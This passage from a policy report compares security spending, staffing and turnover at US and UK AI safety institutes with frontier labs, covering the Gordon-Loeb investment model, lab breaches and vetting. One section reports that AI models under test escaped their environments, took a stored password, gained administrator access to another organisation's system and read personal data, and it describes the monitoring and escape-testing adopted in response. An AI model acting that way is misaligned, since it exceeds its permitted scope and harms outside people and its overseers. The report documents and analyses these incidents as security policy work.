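| Two posts at every hour | $2.06 million | 21% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| All the parts above | $3.24 million | 32% | 16% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

On a budget of $10 million, the full set would leave less than $7 million for everything else, including the researchers and computing for the institute's main work. Doubling CAISI's appropriation would do more for its security than the same percentage increase would do for AISI's, because CAISI would not have to pay the fixed costs again. If CAISI had already bought the full set, it would have almost $17 million left for other work, about two and a half times as much as before.

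The comparison slightly understates security costs at larger institutes, because an institute with $80 million has more staff, tests more models and runs more isolated systems. Even if every item cost twice as much, the total would be $6.5 million, or 8 per cent of the budget, which is a quarter of the share for an institute with $10 million.

The number of posts affects the estimate most. Staffing one round-the-clock post instead of two saves about $1 million, more than the room and the isolation engineers cost together. A small institute with only $2 million for security might reasonably staff one post, or buy monitoring from its host, and spend the rest on isolating its test systems, which the host is less able to do for it.

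### The Gordon-Loeb model

An institute that knows the price of protection still has to decide whether it is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offered a way to decide by asking how much more an organisation should spend to protect a given set of information.

Three quantities describe the information. The first, λ, is the money the organisation loses if a breach occurs. The probability of an attack is t, and v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the organisation spends nothing more. Gordon and Loeb multiply the loss by the probability of an attack and call the result L, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. If the organisation spends z on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is then:

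[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of spending z dollars on security is the reduction in expected loss minus z. The organisation should increase z until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, because any spending beyond that point costs more than it saves.

The result rests on several assumptions about S. Information that is already perfectly safe stays safe, and spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, and enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the organisation likes, but never to zero. Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, a single period and a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. They assume that the organisation can reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the chance that one happens.

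They worked through two families of functions that satisfy these conditions. In one, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In the other, S = v^(αz + 1). For both families, the best level of spending is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss. In the first family with β equal to 1, it is never more than 25 per cent.

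The 1/e ceiling on security spending as a share of expected loss is easiest to see in a simpler family of functions, which Willemson (2006) notes in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* has the same ceiling. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that spending z lowers the probability of a breach from v to S = v × e^(−az), where a measures how well security works. If a breach would cause a loss of L, the best level of spending is ln(avL)/a. Dividing that by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(m)/m, where m = avL. This ratio is close to zero when m is just above 1, because security barely pays for itself, and small when m is very large, because a little money removes nearly all the risk. It peaks at 1/e, when m equals e.

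### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose an institute has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a year, counting both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds. If a breach would cost everyone affected $200 million in total, the expected loss is $20 million and the ceiling is about $7.4 million, more than twice the $3.24 million total above. If the institute counts only its own losses, such as an investigation, new equipment and staff time, and puts them at $5 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the ceiling to about $184,000, which would not pay for one analyst at $200,000.

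The 10 per cent probability and the two loss figures are illustrative. The model's ceiling is proportional to the loss, so whatever the probability, an institute that counts one-fortieth of the damage will have a ceiling one-fortieth as high.

| Loss that the institute counts | Expected loss at 10% | Ceiling on spending | What the ceiling would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $0.18 million | Less than one analyst |
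| $10 million | $1 million | $0.37 million | Less than two analysts |
| $50 million | $5 million | $1.84 million | One post at every hour, with money left over |
| $200 million | $20 million | $7.4 million | All the parts above, more than twice |

A stolen key to an unreleased model would harm the lab that made it, and if the thief used the model to develop a weapon, the victims could be people who had never heard of the institute. Economists call such harm to people outside a decision an externality. It doesn't appear in the institute's accounts, so even a careful director could make a choice that is sensible for the institute but leaves everyone else with far too little protection.

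The $5 million figure may be too low, however. Labs share their models voluntarily and could stop after a serious breach, which would leave the institute with little to do. A director who feared losing a year's appropriation of $10 million would have a ceiling of about $368,000, and one who feared losing five years' funding would have a ceiling of $1.84 million. Accounting for lost access narrows the gap considerably, but $1.84 million would still not cover two posts around the clock.

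When labs share one guard, each does best if another pays. If the $200 million of damage were divided equally among CAISI's five labs, each would expect to lose $4 million a year and could justify spending at most about $1.5 million on security. No lab would then have reason to pay for two monitoring posts on its own, even though the five together would gain from them. Congress and the Treasury are better placed to count the whole loss because they act for everyone who would bear it, but their budget decisions show no sign that they have estimated it.

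Spillovers can also increase spending, because an organisation has some reason to be better defended than its neighbours when attackers look for the weakest target. If the labs' defences push attackers towards an institute, its t in the model rises. Protection then becomes more valuable to the institute, but it has no more money to spend on it.

### What fixed costs do to the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent limit applies to an organisation that already has some security staff and equipment and is deciding whether to add a little more. They state that the result assumes no new fixed costs. If an organisation has to pay a fixed amount F before its protection has any effect, the limit on sensible spending rises by F, and if F is large enough the best choice is to spend nothing.

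Both outcomes can occur at a testing institute. If the $2.06 million for two monitoring posts is a fixed cost and the expected loss is $20 million, the fixed cost raises the ceiling from 37 to 47 per cent of that loss, or about $9.4 million. If the expected loss is $500,000, the fixed cost alone is four times the loss, and the institute should not fund the posts. A small body that counts only its own losses would therefore do without round-the-clock monitoring, which would look like neglect to outsiders.

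The same reasoning gives a rough test of when the full set could be worth buying. If the organisation could adjust the $3.24 million in small steps, the model would justify spending it only when the expected loss was at least $8.8 million, which at a 10 per cent risk means damage of at least $88 million. The threshold is lower if more of the spending is fixed, but the security would still have to reduce the expected loss by more than it cost. Damage of $88 million would be large for the institute but could be small for a company whose most valuable asset is an unreleased model.

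### Objections to the 37 per cent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved their limit on security spending, about 37 per cent of the expected loss, only for particular families of functions. They left open whether it applied to every function that met their conditions, and Willemson showed that it does not. In his example, risk falls along a curve as spending rises, and protection is complete once spending reaches a known price. With suitable values, the best level of spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. If complete protection cost $20 million and the expected loss were also $20 million, an organisation would spend close to $10 million.

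He went further by dropping the technical condition that the function's second derivative be continuous. The best level of spending can then come arbitrarily close to the whole expected loss. This happens when risk falls in almost a straight line as spending rises, because the last dollar then reduces risk nearly as much as the first. Some measures for isolating test systems may behave a little like this. Unplugging a machine from the internet removes one route of attack almost completely, and an organisation has little reason to stop halfway.

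Later work has strengthened support for the number, but exceptions remain. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, credit Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the result to wider families of functions, and acknowledge the counterexamples found by Willemson and Hausken. According to Willemson, Hausken's counterexamples depart further from the original conditions because they include functions in which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more. Spending on a monitoring team fits this pattern when the team has too few people to cover the night.

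A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to determine the probabilities of attack and success, and they call estimates of very large losses problematic. The 10 per cent in the examples above could be 1 per cent or 40 per cent. At 1 per cent, the ceiling for a $200 million loss would fall to about $740,000, and the institute could not justify the full set.

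The Gordon-Loeb model also treats a year as a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts, which suits a testing institute better. Attackers have most reason to target an institute in the weeks before a major release, when its access is most valuable, so a yearly average would understate the protection it needs then. The institute could add shifts in those weeks if it had trained people available.

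Security measures also depend on one another. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) criticises the model for evaluating technical controls that work independently. Monitoring software is of little use without analysts to read the alerts, and analysts can do little if test systems keep no records. A budget that pays for half of the parts in the table above may therefore provide much less than half of the protection.

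Gordon and Loeb also leave out the case where one investment protects several sets of information with related risks. For an institute that holds secrets from several labs, their model therefore understates the value of a shared team, because staff in two posts can guard five companies' keys for little more than the cost of guarding one company's. Sharing also makes a breach worse, since an intruder may reach several companies' material at once.

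The largest objection comes from Gordon and Loeb's original article, which says that their model does not cover "protection of national/public assets" or losses that could be catastrophic. They assume a decision-maker who is indifferent between a certain loss of $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $200 million. Most governments would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a disaster, and the best level of spending rises with their aversion to risk. An institute with access to models that could help someone make a biological weapon is much closer to this case than to a company protecting a customer list.

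In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, modest spending on very vulnerable information can be wasted. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the best level of spending is zero when the chance that an attack succeeds is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Above 70 per cent, protection costs so much that small amounts of spending achieve almost nothing. An institute that expects attacks from the most capable state hacking agencies, the attackers in RAND's two highest security levels, may be in that position. If so, a $10 million institute would gain little by spending a few hundred thousand dollars against them, and would do better to hold less information that they want. In the first family, the best level of spending keeps rising with vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb offer no evidence about which family describes real attackers.

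## How frontier labs' security spending compares

Anthropic almost certainly spends much more on security than CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation, which equals about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's reported annual revenue. In a push that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, at least twice as many people as CAISI could employ if it spent all its money on staff. Yet an unauthorised group gained access to one of the company's most sensitive models that same month. An outside assessment from that spring puts the frontier labs at about the third of RAND's five security levels.

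Anthropic is a useful lab to examine because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and publishes dated updates on its security goals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may spend very different amounts because they differ in size and in what they sell.

### Anthropic's staff and commitments

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, the speaker recalled that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years and would soon double. The speaker was describing Anthropic as an outsider, and the team has probably grown since. Anthropic's August 2026 security statement and published goals do not give a current total.

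Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to harden its defences. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers rotated out of model training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

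CAISI's whole staff is smaller than this temporary group. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so if AISI employs 100 to 200 people, CAISI employs at most about 33 to 67. CAISI's budget implies a similar limit. At an illustrative $200,000 per person, 75 people would use up its entire $15 million for 2026. Both limits are estimates.

The borrowed engineers were not necessarily security specialists, and Anthropic did not say how many worked on security rather than reliability or privacy. At $200,000 a year each, 150 people would cost $7.5 million over three months, or three-quarters of CAISI's annual appropriation. Labs generally pay engineers more than that, so the true cost was probably higher.

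Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and extended its monitoring of individual machines. An institute would benefit from most of these measures, and some, such as closing unneeded accounts, cost little money. But these measures require engineers who can leave other work for weeks. If CAISI has 50 staff, lending ten to such a project would take a fifth of its workforce away from testing models.

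Anthropic moved more people to security and related work in the autumn. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Only some of them will work on security. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that number representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

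Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

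A security budget would not include any revenue lost to a delay like this. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, citing Bloomberg. If the delay reduced one such quarter's revenue by 1 per cent, the loss would be $168 million, almost 17 times CAISI's appropriation. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the real cost could be close to zero if customers are happy with the current models.

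Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its longer-term goals. By January 2027, the company wants central records of all its critical development work, so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, intruders or models. By July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list for protecting its weights and training. These commitments don't specify how much it will spend, and the company can revise them. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for its research on extreme security measures from mid-May to the end of September to put resources into broader improvements first.

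Frontier labs fund some security research jointly. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that the Frontier Model Forum, which he runs, had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. The forum has six member companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and was then nearly three years old. In that time, its members had put roughly as much into this joint work as Congress gives CAISI in one year. The figure does not include what each company spends on its own defences.

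### Estimates of a lab's security budget

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, is the most obvious place to look for a security budget. Press accounts of the filing have highlighted revenue, losses, computing contracts and risks. Unless the filing itself gives a security figure, any total has to be an estimate.

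Revenue is one starting point for the comparison. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure is unaudited, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that Anthropic left the space for its run rate blank in the filing. The figure is plausible, though. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and the $16.8 billion for the third quarter is equivalent to about $67 billion a year.

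A company that spent 0.1% of $65 billion on security would spend $65 million, which is 6.5 times CAISI's appropriation and about four-fifths of AISI's planned budget for 2026–27. The 0.1% share is an assumption, and a cautious one for a company whose most valuable asset is a file that a thief could copy.

Security spending can also be estimated from headcount. If "a few dozen" meant 36 people and Anthropic doubled the team as planned, 72 people at $200,000 each would cost about $14 million. This estimate is low because it uses an old headcount and leaves out software, equipment and outside contractors.

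Companies also often judge their security budgets as a share of IT spending, and a common rule of thumb for ordinary businesses is about a tenth. The rule works poorly for a frontier lab, because most of its technology spending goes on computing to train and run models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is available. A tenth of that would be about $3.7 billion a year, which is hard to believe as a security budget. CAISI's annual appropriation would cover less than two and a half hours of the contract's payments.

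For CAISI, the rule of thumb errs in the opposite direction, giving too small a security budget. On the earlier estimate, basic protections would cost an institute about $3.24 million a year. CAISI would need a technology budget of more than $32 million for a tenth of it to cover that, which is over three times its whole appropriation.

| Basis (all are estimates) | Yearly amount | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
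|---|---|---|
| 72 security staff at $200,000 each | $14 million | 1.4 |
| 0.1% of first-half 2026 revenue, doubled to a full year | $33 million | 3.3 |
| 0.1% of the reported $65 billion run rate | $65 million | 6.5 |
| 1% of the same run rate | $650 million | 65 |
| 10% of the SpaceXAI computing contract | $3.7 billion | About 370 |

The highest estimate is more than 250 times the lowest, so the table gives only a rough idea of what Anthropic spends on security. It is better evidence that Anthropic spends more than CAISI, since even an estimate based on an outdated headcount and modest pay exceeds CAISI's entire appropriation. The comparison with AISI is less certain, because two of the five estimates are well below AISI's planned $80 million and a third is slightly below it.

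### Spending per employee and per secret

A lab has much more to protect than an institute does. Besides weights, it has to protect its training methods, source code, finances and customers' data. Kahawatungu reports that more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year. Keeping their data private and their service running takes up a large part of any lab's security effort, and an institute has no such customers.

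An institute's main secrets are credentials for unreleased models, notes on unfixed weaknesses, test questions about weapons, and companies' confidential documents. The table compares the $65 million estimate for a lab with the $3.24 million that a basic set of protections would cost CAISI. The comparison is based on an assumed 5,000 employees at the lab and 40 at CAISI. CAISI may spend far less than $3.24 million.

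| Measure (all are estimates) | Frontier lab | CAISI | Lab's figure divided by CAISI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $65 million | $3.24 million | 20 |
| Per employee | $13,000 | $81,000 | 0.16 |
| Per kind of secret (five and four) | $13 million | $0.81 million | 16 |
| Per company whose secrets it holds (one and five) | $65 million | $0.65 million | 100 |

CAISI spends more on security per employee than the lab does, assuming the lab has more than about 800 employees. This makes CAISI look well protected, but its figure is high mostly because fixed costs are spread over a small staff. If CAISI paid only for three analysts working business hours, it would still spend $15,000 per employee, slightly more than the lab, and nobody would be watching its systems at night.

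Dividing security spending by the number of kinds of secret it protects comes closer to what an attacker faces, though it wrongly treats every kind as equally valuable. A lab probably spends much more on protecting its weights than its financial information. If half of the $65 million protected weights, which CAISI may not hold, the lab would have about $8 million for each of its other four kinds of secret, ten times what CAISI has per kind.

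The company-by-company comparison is the least favourable to CAISI, but it exaggerates the problem because each lab shares only a small part of what it knows. Some institute spending also protects the labs. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the two institutes' testing with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Budget comparisons count that work as institute research, although it also reduces risk at the lab.

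Institutes face attackers no weaker than those frontier labs face. Anthropic told investors that it could lose data to states, insiders and people hired under false identities, and that outsiders could pressure its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The same could happen at an institute. A false recruit could reach a larger share of the secrets in a team of 40, where several people may need the same test systems, than in a company of thousands, where one employee might have access to very little.

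Meserole told the subcommittee that skilled attackers may not have bothered in the past with poorly defended targets such as small utilities and local governments, but that AI will probably change this by automating more of the work. An institute with keys to unreleased models was always worth an attacker's time. Meserole also expects AI to help defenders read large volumes of alerts, particularly where security teams are small. An institute that could trust such a tool might need fewer analysts, but it would still need someone to act on the alerts.

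### Breaches at labs

In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, the author lists four reported security failures at two labs.

| Date | Lab | What outsiders reached | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Private information about its technology | A hacker got into the internal messaging system |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Early information about Claude Mythos Preview | A misconfigured content management system |
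| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code for the Claude Code application | Accidental exposure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos Preview itself | Access that a contractor had received |

As the essay describes them, none of these cases involved copying a model's weights. The two in March were mistakes by Anthropic, and a larger budget does not reliably prevent mistakes. It may create more chances for them, because a fast-growing company has more systems to configure and more contractors to supervise.

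The April case is the most relevant to testing institutes. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early use of the model. Even perfect security on Anthropic's own network might not have prevented this, because the group got in through a third party. CAISI and AISI are also third parties with access to models, sometimes including versions without safeguards.

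Anthropic's August statement does not mention the contractor. In it, the company describes the hardening effort as proactive and says it began in early April because of the rapid growth in its use of AI agents and the interest that well-resourced attackers would take in Mythos. That timing does not show whether the breach influenced any of the work.

The statement discusses the July disclosures, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In its October filing, Anthropic counted four models that had reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times, citing Reuters. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data.

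Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the July incidents because a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open. That fairly explains how the models got out, but Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the tests. The hardening effort that occupied 150 engineers had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

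Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests without internet access and keep the keys to the model outside the test environment by default. Before each set of tests, the organisation should have the model try to escape, under close human supervision. During the tests, an automatic monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope and alert a person.

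The testers would have to pay for much of this. An institute would need engineers to build the environments and, if tests ran overnight, someone available to respond. On the earlier estimate, two engineers for isolation and one round-the-clock post would cost about $1.4 million a year, or 14 per cent of CAISI's appropriation. The same amount is about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's reported annual revenue.

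Breach counts are poor evidence of whether security spending works. Outsiders don't know how many attacks a lab's defences stopped, and a company with good monitoring will discover incidents that a poorly monitored one would miss. But the four cases do show that a large budget is not enough, particularly when other organisations have access.

### Which RAND level the labs reach

The same essay judges the labs' security to be "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not the most capable state agencies. This is one person's view, and the essay does not describe an inspection of any lab. It cites Anthropic's practice of allowing only approved programs to run on certain systems, which RAND places at SL4. It also cites Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network, although SL4 would require hardware to enforce them. The essay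 finds some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, but with less public detail.

The essay also supports a lower rating. According to it, Anthropic's recent incidents "demonstrate a low baseline security posture", and a lab at SL3 ought to be able to stop a group that gets in through a contractor. The two judgements are compatible if Anthropic guards its weights much better than access to its models, since a lab could be at SL3 for its weights and still be vulnerable to a stolen password.

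In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It does not give itself a RAND level, but this goal sounds closer to SL3 than to SL4. Anthropic also says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires additional security controls during development once a model reaches, or is likely to reach, the highest risk category, even if OpenAI never releases it. One essayist welcomes the principle but finds the specific measures and timelines vague or missing.

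Progress beyond SL3 appears to be slow even with ample money. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype work environments cut off from other networks, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff down, but had prioritized other work over the matching physical security. Mathur reported that by the end of November Anthropic had restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

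Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's available funds at $131 billion, so the company could easily have afforded guards and locked rooms. It lacked people and time, and stricter isolation also slows research. An institute with $10 million would have the same problems, with fewer engineers and no spare money.

The labs' security level affects how much an institute gains from stronger protection. If a state agency can already break into a lab at SL3, moving an institute to SL4 does little to protect secrets that the lab also holds. The gain is larger for material that exists only at the institute, such as AISI's notes on a weakness it has not yet reported, and for collections that combine several labs' secrets. Institutes would also gain more from moving to SL4 if the labs got there first.

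## Short-term hiring, pay and staff turnover

Anthropic could move about 150 engineers to security and related work within weeks, while the institutes struggle to keep their staff. CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. At least four of the six people who led AISI in March 2025 have since left those posts. Neither institute publishes a turnover rate or a median length of service, so senior departures are the best evidence available, although senior staff may not be typical.

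Turnover affects security because an institute must close the accounts and cancel the keys of everyone who leaves, and those people still remember what they saw. There is no public case of someone leaving either institute and taking a lab's secrets with them. But late removal of access has caused serious breaches elsewhere, and an institute that hires people for two years at a time has to remove access on time far more often than one whose staff stay for eight.

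### How the institutes hire

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. These specialists would spend a few years in government and then return to industry or research.

US agencies can bring in short-term staff in several ways. A term appointment is a government job with a fixed length, usually one to four years. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, and possibly two more. Companies cannot lend staff under the act, so an OpenAI engineer who wanted to join CAISI would normally have to resign. A special government employee can work for an agency for up to 130 days a year and may keep an outside job. There is no public count of how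 many CAISI staff work under each arrangement.

Short-term hiring arrangements carry different security risks. Someone on a term appointment has one employer and a known leaving date. A professor on loan has two employers, two email accounts and probably two laptops, and will return to a university where colleagues may work with frontier labs. A special government employee may do paid work elsewhere in the same week.

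AISI uses fixed-term contracts, and its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, also mentions secondments and consulting contracts. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. A May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the staff at roughly 100, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The head of its red team, which tries to defeat models' safeguards, was a 25-year-old American who had chosen AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

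Staff exchanges add to the number of people coming and going. Britain's agreement with Australia provides for exchanges between AISI and the new Australian AI Safety Institute, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Exchanges raise questions that ordinary appointments do not, such as whether the host accepts the other country's vetting and which institute cancels the visitor's access at the end.

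On 31 March 2026, AISI's host department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had 186 people on loan from other organisations and had lent out 76 of its own, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Of those on loan to the department, 58 were not on its payroll. A department that relies on payroll records to alert its IT team when someone leaves will miss people like these. DSIT also states that it does not hold the central information needed to give the average likely length of these loans.

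The department reported 253 contractors earning at least £245 a day on 31 March 2026, 183 of whom had been there for less than a year. It reported the same total for contractors who worked there at any point during the year, which would mean that none had left in twelve months. That is hard to believe for such a short-term workforce. It may be only a mistake in the accounts, but it may also mean that the department does not keep a reliable count of contractors who leave. The figures cover the whole department, and AISI's own records could be better.

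### Pay for researchers and for security staff

AISI advertises most of its jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or about $86,000 to $193,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. US civil service pay normally stops at just under $200,000, so the two institutes can pay their most senior specialists about the same. Labs pay much more. The lab figures in the table are approximate and come from the base salary ranges in advertisements for US jobs over the past two years.

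| Job | Yearly pay | Shares in the company |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most advertised jobs | $86,000 to $193,000 | No |
| US civil service, usual ceiling | Just under $200,000 | No |
| Security specialist at a large company, according to UnderDefense | More than $200,000 | Often |
| Security engineer at a frontier lab | Roughly $250,000 to $400,000 | Yes |
| Researcher at a frontier lab | Roughly $300,000 to $500,000, sometimes far more | Yes |

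AISI's highest usual offer is about 60 per cent of the midpoint of the labs' pay range for security engineers and slightly under half of the midpoint for researchers. Shares in the labs widen both gaps, particularly at a company like Anthropic that has filed for a stock market listing.

Although the gap in salary is larger for researchers, the institutes probably find it harder to attract security engineers. AISI's careers page promises researchers early access to models from several labs, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish, which few other employers can offer. A security engineer at AISI protects laptops, cloud accounts and keys, much as they would at a bank, and cannot publish most of the work. Banks, hospitals and technology companies compete for the same people. Kratsios told the hearing that specialists in testing and evaluation could easily earn more in the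 private sector, but he was not talking about security staff.

AISI pays technical staff more than ordinary civil service rates by splitting their advertised salaries into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it does not count towards the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of base salary. If half of a £145,000 package were base salary, the pension contribution would be about £21,000. That is generous by private-sector standards, but it is worth less to someone who plans to stay for two years than to a career civil servant. AISI's page mentions the allowance only for technical jobs, so an administrator who keeps track of security passes and departing staff may be on the ordinary civil service pay scale.

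The department has little room to offer higher pay. Oliver Ilott, AISI's director until August 2025, then became an interim director general at DSIT, two levels below a minister, on a full-year salary of £135,000 to £140,000. AISI's top advertised package is already larger than that. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, earns £170,000 to £175,000.

An institute could raise pay to reduce turnover, but this would take a much larger share of CAISI's budget than of AISI's. Paying ten security and access staff an extra $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, which is 10 per cent of CAISI's appropriation and a little over 1 per cent of AISI's planned $80 million.

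### Vetting and the wait to start

British government staff go through a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. National security vetting is a further step with three main levels. The Counter Terrorism Check is for people whose work could be useful to terrorists. Security Clearance is for regular access to secret material and includes a check on finances. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to top secret material, adds a long personal interview and inquiries among people who know the applicant.

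The clearance system exists mainly to protect classified government information, but an unreleased model belongs to a company and may not be classified. Because some AISI roles need no vetting, an employee without clearance could have a key to a model without safeguards. It is not publicly known whether AISI has a rule against this. It would make sense to base vetting on the damage a person could do with their access, regardless of how the government classifies the material.

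The residence rules for vetting make the problem harder for an institute that recruits abroad on short contracts. Someone who arrived on a two-year contract would typically qualify for the two lower levels only as the contract ended, and could not expect to qualify for Developed Vetting. AISI can give these people unclassified work, including many of its published research projects, but this leaves fewer people for tests that require access to secrets.

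Delays in getting a security clearance also use up part of a short appointment. The British government's vetting service has aimed to process lower-level clearances in about 25 working days and Developed Vetting in 95, and has at times missed both targets. In the United States, investigations for top secret access have often taken more than six months in recent years. If a clearance took eight months, a CAISI specialist on a two-year term would be unable to do classified work for a third of it.

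A manager who has waited months for a specialist has a strong incentive to grant some access before vetting is finished, particularly if a lab wants results before an upcoming model release. An institute can reduce this incentive by preparing work for new starters that needs no confidential access, such as improving open-source testing software or evaluating models that anyone can download. It can also ask candidates to begin vetting before they resign from their current job, although some will accept another offer while they wait.

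### Changes of director at CAISI

Five changes have affected CAISI's leadership or staff since its first director left.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left |
| February and March 2025 | NIST dismissed probationary staff |
| April 2026 | The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director and dropped him within days |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall became director |
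| July 2026 | Fall resigned, and Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting director as well |
| November 2026 | The Associated Press reported departures and no permanent director |

Kelly left shortly after the change of president. The dismissals that soon followed affected probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. Press reports in February 2025 described plans to dismiss about 500 of them across NIST, but only dozens had lost their jobs by early March. How many of those worked on AI testing is unclear. But the centre was little more than a year old, so nearly everyone it had recruited from outside government was a recent hire and would have had reason to look for another job.

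Accounts of Burns's removal differ. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the joining process. Her article originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI, but her later correction suggests that he never fully started. The Associated Press story on ABC News, however, states that he was hired and then fired within days.

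The difference matters for security because a person partway through joining may already have an account, a pass or a laptop. No report indicates whether Burns had any of these. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military use of its models, and the episode looks more like a political decision than the result of a conflict-of-interest review. Other lab employees will have seen that someone who leaves a well-paid job for CAISI could lose the new one within a week.

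Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, stayed for about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. In July the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

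Raman had been NIST's director for less than a month when he also took charge of CAISI. He has the rest of the agency to run, so he can give the centre only part of his time. CAISI's head has to decide which companies' material it will hold and who may see it, and tell researchers when a test must wait until the isolation is ready. An acting director can do all of this, but may be slower to make unpopular decisions that a successor could reverse.

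The Associated Press did not say how many people had left or who they were. If the plan to move three senior officials to the White House goes ahead, CAISI, which has perhaps 40 staff, will lose some of its most experienced people, though they will remain in government. Their access to CAISI's systems should end on the day they move, unless their new jobs require it.

### Senior moves and turnover at AISI

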